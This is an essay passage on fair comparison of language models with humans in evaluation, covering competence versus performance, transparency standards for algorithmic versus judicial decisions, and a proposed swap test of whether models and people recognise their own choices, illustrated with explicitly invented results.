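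For many jobs we already expect better than typical performance. We don't excuse a surgeon's mistakes because most people would have done worse. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) distinguish two ways of checking that someone or something is fit for a role. These are accreditation, which checks qualifications, and performance audits, which check the quality of the work. They would want both for parole decisions, but think accreditation may be enough for ranking web pages.

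Qualifications are less informative about models than about people. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also follow a client's story, but we can't assume this of a model. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how people project human attributes onto machines, for example by believing that a human exam is a useful test of a fluent model. Experts have human failings too. For example, Zerilli and colleagues cite a review that found prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly.

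The company could instead require that reading order change no more than one decision in 200, whether or not any recruiter could manage that. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on measuring models in human-like ways. They suggest adding tests that reflect how people use models and tests built around problems that only models have. Such a limit can be stricter or more lenient than human performance, but someone has to choose it, and a company selling the model has an incentive to choose a lenient one. We also can't use the limit to judge whether the model responds to reasons in general, because it applies only to one job.

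### Competence and performance

Whichever standard we choose, a failed test may have more than one explanation. Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, but they know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

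Sometimes a difference remains after researchers remove the obstacle. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned grammar. His failure to learn grammar is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak is.

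Firestone proposes three rules for fair comparisons, based mainly on experiments with programs that recognise images:

- *Give machines human limits.* Changes too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made programs view pictures through a simulated human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people.
- *Give people machine limits.* One program called a pattern of visual noise a crossword puzzle, but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
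- *Fit the task to whoever is taking it.* As researchers showed people smaller and smaller pieces of a picture, their ability to recognise it collapsed at a certain size, while the programs' ability declined gradually. But the researchers had selected the pieces using people. With pieces selected using the programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

These rules did not explain every difference. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The networks and people chose between the same two answers, and poorer human eyesight could hardly explain why people did better.

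Firestone's distinction could excuse any failure, since a defender can always suggest another obstacle. The distinction is useful only if researchers remove the suggested obstacle and test again. Huang did this by letting models answer in their own words instead of with "yes" or "no", and found that their views were fairly stable.

### Mistakes in both directions

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models and describe two errors. One, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of the capacity, when something unrelated may have caused it. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher added a few examples to the models' prompts, the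 models did as well as people or better.

A model may also fail a problem because it has to answer immediately, and solve the same problem when it can write a chain of thought. Or it may fail because one process interferes with another. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for judging logical arguments, but that other parts of the model can override it when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world.

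It isn't always clear which obstacles are unrelated to the capacity being tested. Models that could complete patterns of letters did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models could not reason by analogy, while others replied that the new task required counting, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Reason-responsiveness raises the same difficulty. A preference for the label "B" is plausibly an unrelated obstacle. But resisting a user who disagrees without giving an argument is part of the capacity, because someone who recognises a good reason and drops it whenever anyone disagrees has failed to react to it.

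Millière and Rathkopf call the other error mechanistic chauvinism: denying that a capacity is genuine because it works differently from ours. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, didn't add by carrying the 1 as pupils learn to, but if its method gives correct answers for new sums, the model can add. A table of memorised sums would not be enough, because it would fail on any sum it did not contain. The model's false account of carrying the 1 is a failure of self-report and is little evidence about its arithmetic.

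We can just as easily credit a model with a human capacity it lacks. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that classified photographs of tumours partly by whether they contained a ruler, because photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one. A doctor with the same score would have known something about tumours, but much of the program's success may have come from the rulers. Likewise, a language model that cites a candidate's experience may sound like a careful recruiter without having compared anyone's experience.

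People are still a sensible starting point, since they provide the only undisputed examples of thinking in language, and models learn from what people write. Millière and Rathkopf accept this, but would use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as requirements.

### Should algorithms be more transparent than judges?

The choice of standard matters in the debate over how algorithms should explain decisions about people. In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that people can't fully explain their decisions either. The reasons judges give do not reveal the mental processes behind a sentence, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

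They think algorithms should explain decisions at the level people normally use. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her choice without a description of her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires the intentional stance. Explanations from the design stance describe how the parts of a system work together. A driver might learn that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night, without needing to know how the program is built.

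Zerilli and colleagues want the transparency required of a decision to depend on how much is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes it. They would probably accept stricter rules for machines if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, but they knew of no one who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) make this argument in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. Engineers can often describe an algorithm's design more fully than anyone can describe a brain, and they can change it more easily, which makes them more responsible for what it does. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. Its stabilising system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed"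 the plane was climbing doesn't tell an engineer what to fix.

They also argue that some algorithms have no explanation in terms of beliefs. An image-recognition network might decide whether a picture contains a dog using a combination of pixel values such as

*x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³

which corresponds to no belief that anyone could put into words. A design explanation would then be the only one available.

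The crash shows that investigators need design details, but it doesn't show that a driver buying insurance needs them. Günther and Kasirzadeh themselves point out that we also look for a physical cause when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. The pixel example is a better objection to Zerilli and colleagues, because it suggests that some systems can't provide ordinary reasons. But the formula wouldn't help the person affected by the decision either, because she couldn't learn from it whether the network was responding to a dog's legs or to the grass behind them.

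The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, reports another argument against stricter rules for algorithms. If an algorithm is more accurate than the people it would replace, rejecting it because nobody can understand it might do more harm than good. The magazine adds that this argument requires clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

Language models change the dispute because they can produce ordinary reasons for almost anything. They can easily satisfy a rule that requires only the kind of reasons a judge would give, so such a rule gives little protection. The insurance explanation is more useful because an evaluator can check it by changing the driver's record and running the program again. Likewise, if a model says it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, an evaluator should be able to add experience to the application and see whether the decision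 changes.

### What the judgement is for

Someone who wants to know whether a model is a rational agent must first decide what rational agency requires. Millière and Buckner describe demanding accounts, on which a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion, and modest accounts that also cover animals. On a modest account, it may be enough that general procedures, rather than memorised links between particular inputs and outputs, guide the model's changes of state.

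For this purpose, the parity argument implies that it is fair to demand no more of a language model than of a typical person. Researchers should also remove unrelated obstacles before testing, and accept mechanisms that people don't have. They still need positive evidence, such as judgements that change in a consistent pattern when relevant facts change.

Relying on a model's explanation of an important decision is different, because an obstacle that excuses the model does not help the person who received a false explanation. Muralidharan and Savulescu list several things people hope transparency will provide, including fair procedures and the ability to contest a decision or plan around it. An applicant rejected because of her age may spend a year gaining experience if she is told she was rejected for lacking it.

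Here the threshold can come from the stakes. Suppose that accepting a faithful explanation without checking it saves a benefit *B*, and accepting a false one costs *H*. If *p* is the probability that the explanation is faithful, accepting it unchecked is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If checking an explanation takes one hour and accepting a false one does as much harm as losing 19 hours, the explanation must be at least 95% likely to be faithful to be accepted unchecked. If the harm is equivalent to only one hour, 50% is enough. These thresholds don't depend on human accuracy, which matters only when choosing between a model's explanation and a person's. In that case, the model should be compared with a qualified person.

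A company that wants to replace human raters needs ratings at least as good as the ones it would otherwise get, whether or not the model is a rational agent. Wu's raters let 91% of swapped replies pass without objection, so it would be odd to reject a model for missing a few. But the company should compare whole rating systems, not one rater with one model. Suppose each person judges 80% of replies correctly and a model judges 85% correctly. If five people make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 94% of the time. Five copies of the model that make the same mistakes will still be right only 85% of the time. Real people share some mistakes too, so their panel would gain less from voting.

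### A matched swap test

A matched version of Wu's experiment could run as follows:

1. Each participant, human or model, picks the better of two chatbot replies in 40 pairs and gives reasons.
2. A later page shows each pair again and marks one reply as the participant's choice. The mark is correct for 30 pairs and wrong for 10.
3. The page asks the participant to explain the choice and says that it is fine to report an error.
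4. At the end, the participant receives a list of all 40 pairs and marks the ones that were wrong.

Some people keep their original answer sheets, while others have only their memories. Models with a record have their original answers and reasons in the context, and models without one start a new conversation that contains only the two replies and the mark.

People without the sheet would still have an advantage over these models, because they can remember choosing. Firestone's rule about giving people the same limits as machines suggests adding a group who see the later page after six weeks, when they have forgotten most of their choices. They would have to work out which reply they would have picked, as a model without a record must.

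The correctly marked pairs show how often participants disown choices they really made. Researchers can then calculate d-prime, which is 0 for anyone who objects equally often to swapped and genuine choices. Here are some invented results:

| Participant | Record | Swaps reported | Genuine choices disowned | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Answer sheet | 95% | 2% | 3.70 |
| People | Memory, same day | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
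| People | Memory, six weeks later | 55% | 25% | 0.80 |
| Model A | Choice and reasons in context | 97% | 1% | 4.21 |
| Model A | None | 75% | 25% | 1.35 |
| Model B | Choice and reasons in context | 90% | 85% | 0.25 |
| Model C | Choice and reasons in context | 10% | 1% | 1.04 |

Model A uses its record at least as well as people use theirs. Without a record, it scores lower than people tested on the same day, but those people had information it lacked. The six-week group is the fairer comparison, and Model A does better than that group.

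We can also work out how well a model without a record could possibly do. Suppose it picks its favourite reply in a share *s* of runs. Its best method is to accept the mark when it is on the favourite and object when it is on the other reply. It will then catch a share *s* of the swaps and disown a share 1 − *s* of its genuine choices, so

d′ = *z*(*s*) − *z*(1 − *s*) = 2*z*(*s*)

This gives 3.29 when *s* is 95% but only 0.25 when *s* is 55%. So for pairs the model finds almost equally good, a low score would not be evidence of a failing, and a high score would suggest that some record of the choice had leaked into the conversation.

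Model B catches almost as many swaps as people with answer sheets, but it also denies having made most of its genuine choices. It apparently agrees that there was an error whenever the page mentions a possible one, so it would have looked excellent in a test without the correctly marked pairs.

Model C hardly ever objects. Its d-prime of 1.04 is the same as that of someone who reports half the swaps and disowns 15% of genuine choices, so its low detection rate partly reflects a high threshold for objecting. If Model C marked 90% of the swapped pairs and 1% of the others on the list at the end, its d-prime would rise to 3.61. That would show it can recognise its choices, although it might have checked its record only when the list prompted it to. If its d-prime stayed near 1, it would probably be failing to use the record.

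An evaluator asking whether Model C can recognise its own choices should use the score from the list. A company that plans to show customers the model's explanations should use the 1.04, because customers won't give the model a list to check.
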